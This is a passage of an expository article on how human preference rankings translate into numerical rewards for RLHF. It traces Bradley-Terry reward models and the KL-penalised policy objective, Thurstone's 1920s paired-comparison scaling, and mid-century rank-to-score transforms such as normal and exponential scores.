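# What preference rankings reveal about strength of preference in reward learning

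## What a ranking says and what a reward needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as the right tone or how much to explain. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments and gives each response a numerical score (the reward), and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that it is now one part of what developers call post-training, alongside imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

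The people in this process mostly supply an order, by picking the better of two responses or arranging several from best to worst. Training then uses numbers, and the sizes of the gaps between them affect what the model learns. An order doesn't specify the sizes of these gaps, so they are introduced when the ranking is converted into a reward. This problem is older than language models. In the late 1920s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone derived distances between items from disagreement among judges, and between 1938 and 1963 statisticians worked out what numbers to assign to the positions in a single ranking.

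### From sampled responses to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as the canonical one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The resulting "supervised" model then produced several responses to each prompt. A language model draws each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses.

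An annotator read between four and nine responses and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another. It gives one comparison for every pair of responses, so a ranking of four gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The usual reason for asking people to compare texts instead of scoring them, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that a person can reliably tell which of two paragraphs is better but cannot put a meaningful number on either. Some projects collect graded labels such as "much better", but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to reduce these to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

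The next step is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its usual justification assumes that every response to a prompt has an unobserved reward that measures its quality, and that the annotator's choices give indirect evidence about this reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The unobserved reward is the response's latent utility. Strength of preference is how much better the annotator considers one response than another, and on this assumption it is the gap between their latent utilities.

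The Bradley-Terry model connects the gap to the choice. If responses $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that the annotator prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With scores of 3 and 1 the difference is 2, and the annotator should choose the first response about 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, since only the difference enters.

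To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss over all the comparisons. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A reward model that scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one has a loss of 0.13 on that pair. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Adding a constant to every score does not change the loss, which let the InstructGPT team shift the scores so that the human-written answers had an average score of zero.

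In the last step annotators drop out. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It answers fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

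The first term is the average reward over prompts and sampled responses. The second penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the supervised model it started from. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards odd responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

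### Four answers and three sets of utilities

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day, and an annotator only ranks four answers from best to worst as A, B, C, D. Each row below is a set of latent utilities that fits this ranking.

| | A | B | C | D | What the answers might be like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even gaps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Each is somewhat less complete than the one above it |
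| One bad answer | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0 | A, B and C are correct and differ in wording; D gives a dangerous dose |
| One good answer | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | Only A answers the question |

Each row is a monotone transformation of the others, which means that the scores change but their order stays the same. An affine transformation multiplies every score by one positive constant and adds another constant, so it also preserves the ratios of the gaps between scores. No affine transformation turns one row into another, because the gap between A and B is equal to the gap between C and D in the first row, 28 times smaller in the second, and 28 times larger in the third.

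A ranking would be all the developer needed if a policy could always give the best available answer to every prompt, because the policy would always answer A. But a policy chooses among responses with some probability for each. Suppose one policy always gives B, and another gives A half the time and D half the time. The second has an average reward of 1.5 in every row. The first has 2 with even gaps, 2.9 with one bad answer and 0.2 with one good answer, so it does better in the first two rows and much worse in the third. To beat a policy that always gives B, a policy that mixes A and D must give A more than 67% of the time in the first row, 97% in the second and 7% in the third.

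The ranking settles some comparisons between lotteries. If it places A above B and B above C, a policy split evenly between A and B beats one split evenly between B and C whatever the utilities are, because switching from the second to the first only moves probability up the ranking. The ranking may not be enough to settle the comparison when a switch moves some probability up and some down.

The KL penalty ensures that the trained policy remains a lottery. According to the standard derivation, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduces, the best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

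$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The three rows rank the answers the same way but lead to quite different models. If the reference model gives each of the four answers a 25% chance and $\beta$ is 1, a model trained on the even row produces A 64% of the time, compared with 36% for the row with one bad answer and 86% for the row with one good answer. B and C together make up 32%, 62% and 10% of the answers, respectively.

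A policy also has to serve many prompts, and improving its response to one can worsen its response to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with two models and three prompts. The first model avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 in utility. The second does better on the other two prompts, by 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, while adding up utilities favours the first by 100 to 0.4.

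Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a run of DPO, a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. This was a single run, and a higher loss on a pair does not necessarily mean a visibly worse answer. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training improves all prompts together, without trade-offs.

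### Which changes of reward are harmless

Some differences between sets of rewards make no difference to the choice of policy, and Whitfill and Slocum prove exactly which. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ put all policies in the same order of average reward if and only if

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x)$$

for some constant $a > 0$ and some number $b(x)$ for each prompt. One direction is easy to see. Every policy has to answer every prompt, so a bonus of $b(x)$ for any response to prompt $x$ raises all policies equally, and multiplying everything by $a$ stretches the differences between policies without reversing any.

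The converse also holds. Average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a half-and-half mixture of two policies earns the midpoint of their averages. If two reward functions order all policies alike, the second average must be an increasing function of the first. This function must preserve midpoints and all other mixtures, so it is a straight line with slope $a$. Subtracting $a$ times the first reward from the second therefore leaves a remainder whose average is the same for every policy. The remainder cannot vary between responses to the same prompt, because shifting probability from one response to another would then change its average.

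Any other change of rewards changes the ordering of at least one pair of policies. For example, the constant $a$ has to be the same for all prompts, so rescaling each prompt's rewards to put the best and worst responses 1 point apart can change which policy scores higher, even though it looks harmless. In the medical example, each of the three improvements would then count as 1, and the model with the dangerous error would score higher.

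The theorem is related to a classical result about choice under risk. Positive affine transformations are the only changes to a utility function that preserve all preferences over lotteries. This result goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) restate it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The theorem also relies on the same kind of assumptions, since average reward is the right measure only if preferences over policies obey certain axioms. The most demanding is independence, which requires that a preference between two policies stay the same when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion.

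The percentages in the painkiller example (67, 97 and 7) define the utility of B by the gamble someone would accept in its place. Reading them as a measure of how much better B *feels* than D takes a further assumption. *Expected utility* (2002), an entry on the economist John Quiggin's site, describes how the early theorists resisted this reading. Leonard Savage warned against confusing the two notions, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The gambling sense is the relevant one for a policy that maximises average reward, but annotators may not have it in mind when they call a response "much better".

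The KL penalty adds a smaller qualification, because it makes the scale of the rewards matter. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt still changes nothing, but with $\beta$ fixed, multiplying all rewards by $a$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. For example, doubling the rewards in the even row of the table raises A's share from 64% to 86%. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this dependence on scale by treating the penalty as a fixed limit on how far the policy may move, so multiplying the rewards has no effect.

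### Two questions about the gaps

A single ranking from someone who never wavers shows that A is better than B, but not how much better. People do waver, though, and if they waver more over close pairs, how often they choose A over B gives some information about the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that if annotators' errors follow the Bradley-Terry curve exactly, and they compare each pair an unlimited number of times, a learner can recover the gaps, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only the order. They also warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not have this property.

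Opinions differ on how much this helps in practice. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that ordinary reward models already pick up some strength of preference, partly through choice probabilities and partly through how they generalise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that populations whose preferences differ fundamentally in welfare terms can produce identical comparison data.

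Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, whatever the data contain, so some rule has to supply it, even if that rule only assigns fixed points to each rank. *GOPO* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between ordinal supervision and cardinal optimisation. A developer who scores the ranked painkiller answers 3, 2, 1, 0 has chosen the utilities in the first row of the table. If the annotator's utilities were those in the second row, training will treat the step from C down to D, which recommends a dangerous dose, as no larger than the step from A to B, which differ only in wording.

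## 1927 to 1931: distances from disagreement among judges

Louis Leon Thurstone taught psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities, at the University of Chicago in the 1920s. In a typical experiment, a person judged which of two small cylinders was heavier. In *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931), an address to fellow psychologists, Thurstone recalled that he liked the logic of the field but found its content dull. So he applied the logic to other questions, such as which of two crimes was more serious. The seriousness of a crime has no physical measure, so he had to build the scale from the judgments alone.

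*The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) explains the idea in plain terms. Suppose 90% of judges say that crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55% say that B is worse than C. Then A and B are much further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C are. These distances come from counting how many judges disagree, even though no judge has said anything about distance.

### The law of comparative judgment

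*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives the formal version. A person who looks at a specimen of handwriting has some inner reaction to its quality, and that reaction varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone called it the discriminal process, leaving open whether it is mental or physiological. Its most common value is the specimen's scale value, $S$, and its standard deviation is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, $\sigma$. An odd or ambiguous specimen has a large dispersion.

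When someone compares two specimens, each evokes a reaction, and the person picks the one whose reaction is higher at that moment. If the two distributions overlap, the worse specimen sometimes wins, and it wins less often the further apart the scale values are. The difference between two normally distributed reactions is itself normal, with mean $S_1-S_2$. Specimen 1 wins whenever this difference is positive, so its share of wins is the area of a normal curve above zero. Working backwards from the share to the mean gives the law:

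$$S_1-S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two reactions in the same judgment, and $x_{12}$ is the normal deviate for the share of judgments that favour specimen 1. The deviate is 0 for a share of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions.

Every use of the equation requires that the items lie on a single line of "more" and "less" and that the reactions be normally distributed. The judge must also always report the higher reaction, however small the difference, and may not declare a tie. For a single judge, Thurstone treated normality as a definition, since he spaced the scale to make the reactions normal. This condition can still fail a test, because the same spacing has to produce normal distributions for all the items.

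The equation has too many unknowns to solve as it stands, so Thurstone set out five cases. Each case adds an assumption to the ones before it, except Case II, which replaces the single judge of Case I with a group.

| Case | Assumption |
|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times, and $r$ is the same for all pairs |
| II | Many people judge each pair once, and their reactions to each item are normal across the group |
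| III | $r$ is zero |
| IV | The dispersions differ only a little |
| V | The dispersions are all equal |

Even in Case I, the judge must compare at least five items. With five items there are nine unknowns (four scale values, four dispersions and $r$) and ten pairs, whereas with four items there are seven unknowns and only six pairs.

Thurstone defended the assumption of zero correlation by citing two effects with opposite influences on $r$. It becomes more positive when a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and more negative when a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse by contrast. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) point out in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that Case V requires only that the correlation be equal for all pairs. When dispersions are also equal, the correlation changes only the unit of the scale.

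If the common dispersion serves as the unit, Case V reduces the law to

$$S_1-S_2 = \sqrt{2}\;x_{12}.$$

Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that nobody should assume equal dispersions without testing for them. He nevertheless seems to have used it more than any other case, according to *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007). The Bradley-Terry model has the same form as Case V, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

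The assumption of equal dispersions matters a great deal when inferring distances from votes. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, each with a dispersion 50% larger than the one before. He placed B one of A's standard deviations above A, and C one of B's standard deviations above B. The second distance is one and a half times the first, but both comparisons produce a 71% majority for the better specimen because the judges' greater uncertainty about C offsets the extra distance.

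### Three specimens by hand

Suppose 100 judges compare three specimens in pairs, and 69 prefer A to B, 83 prefer B to C, and 93 prefer A to C. The table shows each share as a normal deviate, along with the average of each row, which counts a specimen's comparison with itself as zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 69% → 0.50 | 93% → 1.48 | 0.66 |
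| B | 31% → −0.50 | 0 | 83% → 0.95 | 0.15 |
| C | 7% → −1.48 | 17% → −0.95 | 0 | −0.81 |

The averages are the scale values. Tsukida and Gupta note that Frederick Mosteller later proved that they are the least-squares fit to the deviates. A is 0.51 above B, B is 0.96 above C, and A is 1.47 above C. Multiplying by $\sqrt2$ converts these distances to 0.72, 1.36 and 2.08 in units of a single specimen's dispersion.

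Distances between three positions on a line always add up, so the check has to use the raw deviates. The step from A to B (0.50) and the step from B to C (0.95) sum to 1.45, and the judges' direct comparison of A with C gave 1.48. Converting the scale values back into percentages gives predicted majorities of 69.5%, 83.1% and 92.9%, all within half a percentage point of the votes.

If only 75 judges had preferred A to C, the direct deviate would have been 0.67, less than half of 1.45. The best-fitting scale would then have predicted 59%, 75% and 82%, while the actual votes would have been 69%, 83% and 75%. No spacing of three points on a line fits such votes under Case V, so a poor fit can reveal that the method has failed.

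Thurstone described a graphical form of the check in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927). It uses two items as standards. For every other item, it plots the deviate from the comparison with the first standard against the deviate from the comparison with the second. A straight line supports the assumption of a normal distribution, and a slope of one supports the assumption of equal dispersions.

More items make the test harder to pass. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone asked 239 Chicago undergraduates to underline, in each of 210 pairs of nationalities, the one they would rather associate with. Twenty distances reproduced the 210 percentages with an average error of 3 points. When the same pair appeared twice on the form, the two percentages differed by about 2 points on average, so unreliable answers may account for much of the error.

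### From many rankings to paired proportions

Paired comparison is tedious because 20 items make 190 pairs. Sorting the 20 items into one order is far quicker, and that order implies an answer to every pair. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone worked out how to use such orders for measurement. He first noted that the increments between successive ranks are "ordinarily entirely unknown". He made an exception for items whose values can be assumed to follow a normal distribution, but thought that nobody could assume this of ten or twenty items.

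He got around the difficulty by collecting rankings from many people. Tallying the judgments implied by these rankings gives the share of people who place one item above another, and the law of comparative judgment converts that share into a distance. The procedure treats a preference implied by a ranking as equivalent to one stated about a pair by itself. Barnhart (1939) makes this assumption explicit in *A Computational Short Cut in Determining Scale Values for Ranked Items*.

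Barnhart contrasts this with an older method, which W. H. Winch used in 1909 to study colour preferences. It gives first place 1 point, second place 2, and so on, and adds up the points. This yields the average rank, or Borda score, in which each extra comparison won counts the same. Thurstone's conversion gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% of the votes adds 0.25 to the deviate, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

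Tallying hundreds of rankings pair by pair was heavy work in 1931, so Thurstone devised a shortcut that needs only a table of how often each item landed in each place. Let $p_{ak}$ be the share of people who put A in place $k$, $p_{bk}$ the share who put B there, and $q_{bk}$ the share who put B in a better place than $k$. Then the share who prefer B to A is approximately

$$\sum_k p_{ak}\,q_{bk} + \tfrac12\sum_k p_{ak}\,p_{bk}.$$

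The first sum covers the cases where B ranks above A. The second covers the cases where both would have the same rank, which cannot happen in a real ranking, and splits them evenly. Thurstone considered the even split close enough for more than 10 or 15 items but unsatisfactory for five or six, so he derived a longer formula for short lists. On 370 people's rankings of 20 handwriting specimens, the shortcut differed from the full count by 0.8 percentage points on average.

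The multiplication also assumes that where a judge places A is independent of where the same judge places B. Suppose half the judges rank four items A, B, C, D and the other half rank them C, D, A, B. Every judge places A above B, but the formula gives 75% instead of 100%, because the table of places doesn't record which placements came from the same judge. Anyone with the original rankings can now avoid this error by counting the pairs by computer.

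Thurstone also concluded from the close fit that the correlation $r$ in his law really was zero. The rankings cannot establish this. A judge in a generous mood raises all the specimens together, which leaves their order unchanged, so rankings would not show this kind of correlation even if it were strong. Andrich's *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978) gives a better reason for leaving it out, which is that a judge's general leniency cancels whenever the judge compares one item with another.

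### Hevner's three scales

The 370 rankings came from an experiment by Kate Hevner, whom Thurstone supervised. In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930), Hevner asked whether different ways of collecting judgments lead to the same distances. She had 320 people, from schoolchildren to handwriting experts, write the phrase "A very good explanation" on a card. Ten adults sorted the cards into seven piles by quality. Hevner used the result to choose 72 specimens that ran evenly from best to worst, and chose 20 of those for closer study.

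Students at four colleges then received an envelope with three tasks, which took about an hour, and 370 of them completed everything correctly. They sorted the 72 specimens into eleven piles from best to worst, a method known as equal-appearing intervals. They also ranked the 20 specimens and judged all 190 pairs of them. Hevner applied Case V to the rankings and the pairs, and for the piles she took each specimen's median position.

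The scales from rankings and from pairs agreed closely. When the two scales were plotted against each other, the 20 specimens fell near a straight line with a slope of 1.18 and an intercept close to zero. One scale was therefore about 18% longer than the other, but the ratios of the gaps between specimens were nearly the same on both. The scale values also reproduced the observed percentages with an average error of 2.4 points for the pairs and 1.2 points for the rankings.

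Both scales had a curved relation to the scale from the piles, so the piles implied different ratios between the gaps. Hevner trusted the piles least. Judges could not place a specimen beyond the end piles, which skewed the distributions for specimens near either end, and she had no test of internal consistency for that method.

Her result is good evidence that rankings can replace separate comparisons, at least for handwriting, but weaker evidence that the distances are correct. The two scales that agreed came from the same people and the same formula, which defines distance by how often judges disagree. The students tried to space the specimens themselves only in the pile task, and that spacing was different. The end effect may explain all of the discrepancy, or the differences in quality that people feel may not match how often they confuse the specimens.

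### When nobody disagrees

The normal deviate for a share of 100% is infinite, so if every judge prefers A to B, Case V puts no limit on the distance between A and B. A single ranking, or 370 identical ones, has this problem for every pair, because each share is 0% or 100%.

Thurstone met the difficulty in his study of nationalities. Extreme shares are unreliable even when the judges are not unanimous. With 100 judges, a drop from 99 votes to 98 moves the deviate by 0.27, while a drop from 55 to 54 moves it by 0.03. Thurstone therefore dropped all shares above 97% or below 3%. He noted that he could not scale items far apart directly because so many of their shares were 0% or 100%. He measured only the gaps between neighbours in the overall order and added them up, and Hevner did the same. None of her 370 judges ranked specimen 20 above specimen 1, but the distance between them is finite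 because a chain of specimens, each easily confused with the next, connects them.

The chain works only if the set contains such intermediate items. A hundred annotators ranking the four painkiller answers from the previous section might well disagree about the order of A, B and C, which are all correct, but all agree that D, with its dangerous dose, comes last. Thurstone's method would then place the first three close together but could not measure how far D falls below them, which is the gap that matters most for safety. For this reason, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, restrict the method to differences small enough that observers vary in their answers.

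Statisticians have ways to force a finite distance. One that Tsukida and Gupta list is to move half a vote to the losing side. This gives a deviate of 1.64 with 10 unanimous judges, 2.58 with 100, and 3.29 with 1,000, so the distance depends on the number of judges. Tsukida and Gupta prefer to fit all the scale values together by maximum likelihood, so that other comparisons can limit the distance between a unanimous pair. But if an item wins every comparison, the fit keeps improving as its value rises. A prior assumption that very large values are unlikely keeps the value finite, and the distance then depends partly on that assumption.

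### One wavering judge or many firm ones

The law originally described one person judging the same pair hundreds of times, but nearly all of Thurstone's data came from hundreds of people who judged each pair once. In his study of crimes, where 266 students compared 19 offences, he called this substitution "a weak point in the argument", and Bramley calls it a much bigger assumption than the one in Case I. Thurstone thought it was safe for handwriting as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group.

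Andrich's analysis helps to separate the kinds of variation involved. He writes the reaction of person $v$ to item $j$ as

$$D_{vj} = \alpha_j - \tau_v + \varepsilon_{vj},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the item's scale value, $\tau_v$ is the person's general severity and $\varepsilon_{vj}$ is momentary error. Subtracting one item's reaction from another's removes $\tau_v$, so it does no harm to mix strict judges with lenient ones. A person's particular liking for one of the items is another matter, as Andrich notes, because it affects all of that item's comparisons and does not cancel.

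Suppose the members of a group prefer A to B by 1 unit on average, and each person's momentary error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If everyone has the same preference, 84% choose A and the deviate is 1. If preferences instead vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt5$, only 67% choose A, and the deviate is 0.45. The average preference is equally strong in both groups, but judged by the deviate it appears less than half as strong in the second.

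This distorts the scale when people differ in taste over some items and agree about others, because the contested gaps come out too short. If tastes varied equally over all pairs, every distance would shrink by the same factor and the relative distances would not change. In the nationality data, the fit was worst for Jews, with an average error of 6 points. Jewish students made up 15% of the group, and Thurstone wrote that prejudice against them was common among the rest, so he suspected that attitudes might form two clusters.

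Thurstone also proposed to measure a group's intolerance by the spread of its scale values. He wrote that a wide spread indicates preferences that are both strong and uniform, but the measure does not separate these two properties. A group that is indifferent between two nationalities splits 50 to 50, and so does a group in which half the members strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. In both cases the distance between the nationalities is zero, so the second group would count as tolerant. Thurstone did say that scale values describe the judges as much as the things they judge, and he preferred a different kind of questionnaire for measuring individuals.

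Asking the same person a question twice would help separate wavering from settled differences in taste. The nationality forms repeated 21 of the pairs, but Thurstone used the repeats to see how much the group's percentages shifted. He did not report how many students changed their answers, and a percentage can stay the same while many people switch in opposite directions.

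## 1938 to 1963: numbers from a single ranking

Thurstone doubted that anyone could assume a normal distribution for the items in a short list. In 1938 the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates published a table of scores that relies on that assumption. In a list of four, the best item scores 1.03, the next 0.30, and the last two −0.30 and −1.03. *Impact of Rank-Based Normalizing Transformations on the Accuracy of Test Scores* (Solomon and Sawilowsky, 2009) traces the practice of putting ordinal data on a continuous scale to this table.

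A rank-to-score transform assigns a number to each position in a ranking. It uses one ranking from one judge, so it cannot infer the gaps between scores from disagreement among judges or changes in one judge's answers, which is how Thurstone inferred them.

### Expected values of ordered draws

Suppose that each item's latent utility is an independent draw from one known distribution, and that the judge ranks the $n$ items without error. Count positions from the bottom, so that $k=1$ is the worst item and $k=n$ the best. The item in position $k$ then has the $k$-th smallest of $n$ draws, which statisticians call the $k$-th order statistic. Its expected value is

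$$E[U_{(k)}]=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\,p^{k-1}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp.$$

Here $p$ is a percentile of the distribution, written as a fraction, and $F^{-1}(p)$ is the utility at that percentile. The rest of the integrand is the probability density of the $k$-th smallest draw at $p$, with $k-1$ draws below it and $n-k$ above. If only the rank is known about the item, this expected value is the estimate of its utility with the smallest average squared error.

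The ranking determines which item gets which $k$. Everything else in the formula comes from the assumed distribution $F$. Four independent draws from any continuous distribution are equally likely to fall in each of the 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four items has probability 1/24 under every candidate for $F$ and is not evidence for one over another. Ranking more lists of newly drawn items would not help, because each ranking would again have probability 1/24 under every candidate.

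Thurstone's law also involves unobserved draws, and Marden's *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (2017) classes it among the "order statistic" models. But Thurstone could estimate a separate average for each item from many judgments. A single ranking doesn't allow this, so the statistician treats the items as interchangeable before seeing their ranks.

### Equal, normal and exponential scores

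For some distributions, the expected values can be calculated without integration. Four points placed at random on a line from 0 to 1 cut it into five pieces. The pieces have the same average length, so the points lie on average at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Equally spaced scores, the simplest kind, are therefore the expected utilities under a uniform distribution.

The exponential distribution is the usual simple model of a waiting time, such as the life of a light bulb that fails at random and does not wear out. If four bulbs have an average life of 1, the first failure comes after 1/4 on average. Three bulbs then remain, as good as new, and the next failure takes another 1/3. The last two gaps are 1/2 and 1. In general, as the documentation for the statistical routine NAG's *G01DHF* has it, the score of the $k$-th smallest of $n$ observations is

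$$\frac1n+\frac1{n-1}+\dots+\frac1{n-k+1}.$$

These exponential scores also bear the name of I. Richard Savage, who discussed a test based on them in 1956.

The table *Expected values of normal order statistics* lists the normal scores for four items as ±1.02938 and ±0.29701. Only the ratios of the gaps between scores matter here, so the fair comparison between transforms uses the share of the total range that falls in each gap.

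| Scores | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Top gap | Middle gap | Bottom gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Normal | 1.03 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.03 | 36% | 29% | 36% |
| Exponential | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 55% | 27% | 18% |

For four items, normal scores are almost evenly spaced. The spacing becomes less even as the list gets longer, because normal draws are denser in the middle of the distribution than towards the ends. With ten items, the gap between the best and the second best is 0.54, while the gap between the fifth and sixth is 0.25.

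Exponential scores make the top gap three times as large as the bottom one. They suit a case in which most answers are mediocre and an occasional one is excellent. Mirrored scores, with the largest gap at the bottom, would be more suitable if most answers are acceptable and an occasional one is terrible, as in the painkiller example with one dangerous answer. Someone whose utilities matched the exponential scores would give up the second-best answer for a gamble between the best and the worst once the chance of getting the best reached 45%. That threshold would be 67% with equal steps and 82% with the mirrored scores.

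Even when the assumed distribution is right, the gaps between scores are right only on average. If values are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gap between the top two also averages 1, but it is below 0.1 in about 10% of lists and above 2 in about 14%. A transform from ranks to scores gives all these lists the same scores.

### Van der Waerden, Blom and other approximations

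Normal scores were laborious to calculate before computers, so statisticians looked for shortcuts. Their formulas convert a position into a percentile and then look up the normal deviate for that percentile:

$$s_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k-\alpha}{n+1-2\alpha}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. B. L. van der Waerden's version of 1952 has $\alpha=0$, which gives $k/(n+1)$. Gunnar Blom's has $\alpha=3/8$, which gives $(k-\tfrac38)/(n+\tfrac14)$. In 1962 John Tukey proposed $\alpha=1/3$, and a method known as rankits uses $\alpha=1/2$.

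Van der Waerden's formula gives the best of four draws a score of 0.84, the normal deviate for the 80th percentile, because that is where the best draw sits on average. The exact score is higher, at 1.03, because normal deviates rise more and more steeply towards the top, so best draws above the 80th percentile raise the average score more than those below it lower it. Subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ from $k$ corrects for this. According to an explanation quoted by Solomon and Sawilowsky, Blom chose 3/8 as a compromise after conjecturing that the right $\alpha$ always lies between 0.33 and 0.50. For the best of four, Blom's formula gives 1.05, Tukey's 1.02 and rankits 1.15.

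The scores differ mostly in overall scale. The ratio of the top gap to the middle gap is 1.23 for exact normal scores, and the approximations range from 1.16 (van der Waerden) to 1.31 (rankits). Assuming an exponential distribution instead of a normal one changes the ratio much more, to 2.

### What the scores were for

Fisher and Yates's scores let researchers who had only a ranking use methods designed for normally distributed measurements. In 1956, in an early use of rankits, Chester Bliss and two colleagues studied how insecticides and fungicides affected the flavour of apples. Their design took account of the size of a taster's preference as well as its direction.

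Scores like these were mainly used for rank tests, which are tests of whether two groups differ. A researcher pools the observations, ranks them, replaces the ranks with scores and adds up the scores in one group. Suppose two of four patients take a drug and come first and last in a ranking by recovery. With equal steps or normal scores, the treated and untreated pairs have the same total. With exponential scores, the treated pair totals 2.33 and the untreated pair 1.67.

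The test then compares this total with what chance would produce. If the drug does nothing, the treated patients are equally likely to occupy any of the six possible pairs of positions. The researcher can list all six totals and see how unusual the actual one is. This works for any scores fixed in advance. A poor choice of scores makes a real effect harder to detect, but it does not produce extra false positives.

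Each transform is best at detecting small effects under different conditions. Normal scores are best when the data are normal and the treatment shifts everyone by the same amount. Savage's scores are best for exponential lifetimes when the treatment multiplies every lifetime by the same factor. Equal steps, which give the test Frank Wilcoxon introduced in 1945, are best for detecting a shift in logistic data.

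The last case is a problem for anyone who wants to read scores as utilities. The expected values of four ordered logistic draws are ±1.83 and ±0.50, so the end gaps are a third larger than the middle one. A researcher with logistic data has good reason to use equal steps in a test, even though the items may not be evenly spaced. A reward model's training target has to meet the stricter standard of matching the items' actual spacing, because the developer needs the gaps themselves.

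One way to avoid choosing scores is to consider every possible set. Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker (1992), in *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data*, show how to find the smallest and largest test statistic that any increasing scores can produce. They apply this to juvenile court records from a county in New Mexico, where 152 boys and 156 girls had received one of four outcomes, from counselling and release up to referral to court. The $t$ statistic for the difference lies between −5.85 and −4.22 for all such scores, so the evidence that the courts treated boys and girls differently does not depend on how much worse a referral is than counselling. In another example, comparing smokers' and nonsmokers' opinions of an anti-smoking advertisement, the range is −0.81 to 1.05, so no increasing scores produce a significant difference.

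When the range includes the threshold for significance, Kimeldorf and colleagues ask the researcher to justify the scores. They also describe when the choice of scores can change which group has the higher average. All increasing scores give the same group the higher average only if that group has at least as large a share of its members at or above every level. A ranking alone is enough to choose between two lotteries under the same condition.

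### Abelson and Tukey's worst case

A reward needs one definite set of scores, so reporting a range is not enough. In *Efficient Utilization of Non-Numerical Information in Quantitative Analysis* (1963), the psychologist Robert Abelson and John Tukey found a way to choose scores without assuming a distribution. They consider an experimenter who knows the order of several true averages but not the gaps between them, such as crop yields at four doses of fertiliser, if more fertiliser never lowers the yield. The experimenter multiplies each observed average by a weight, with weights that sum to zero, and tests whether the total differs from zero.

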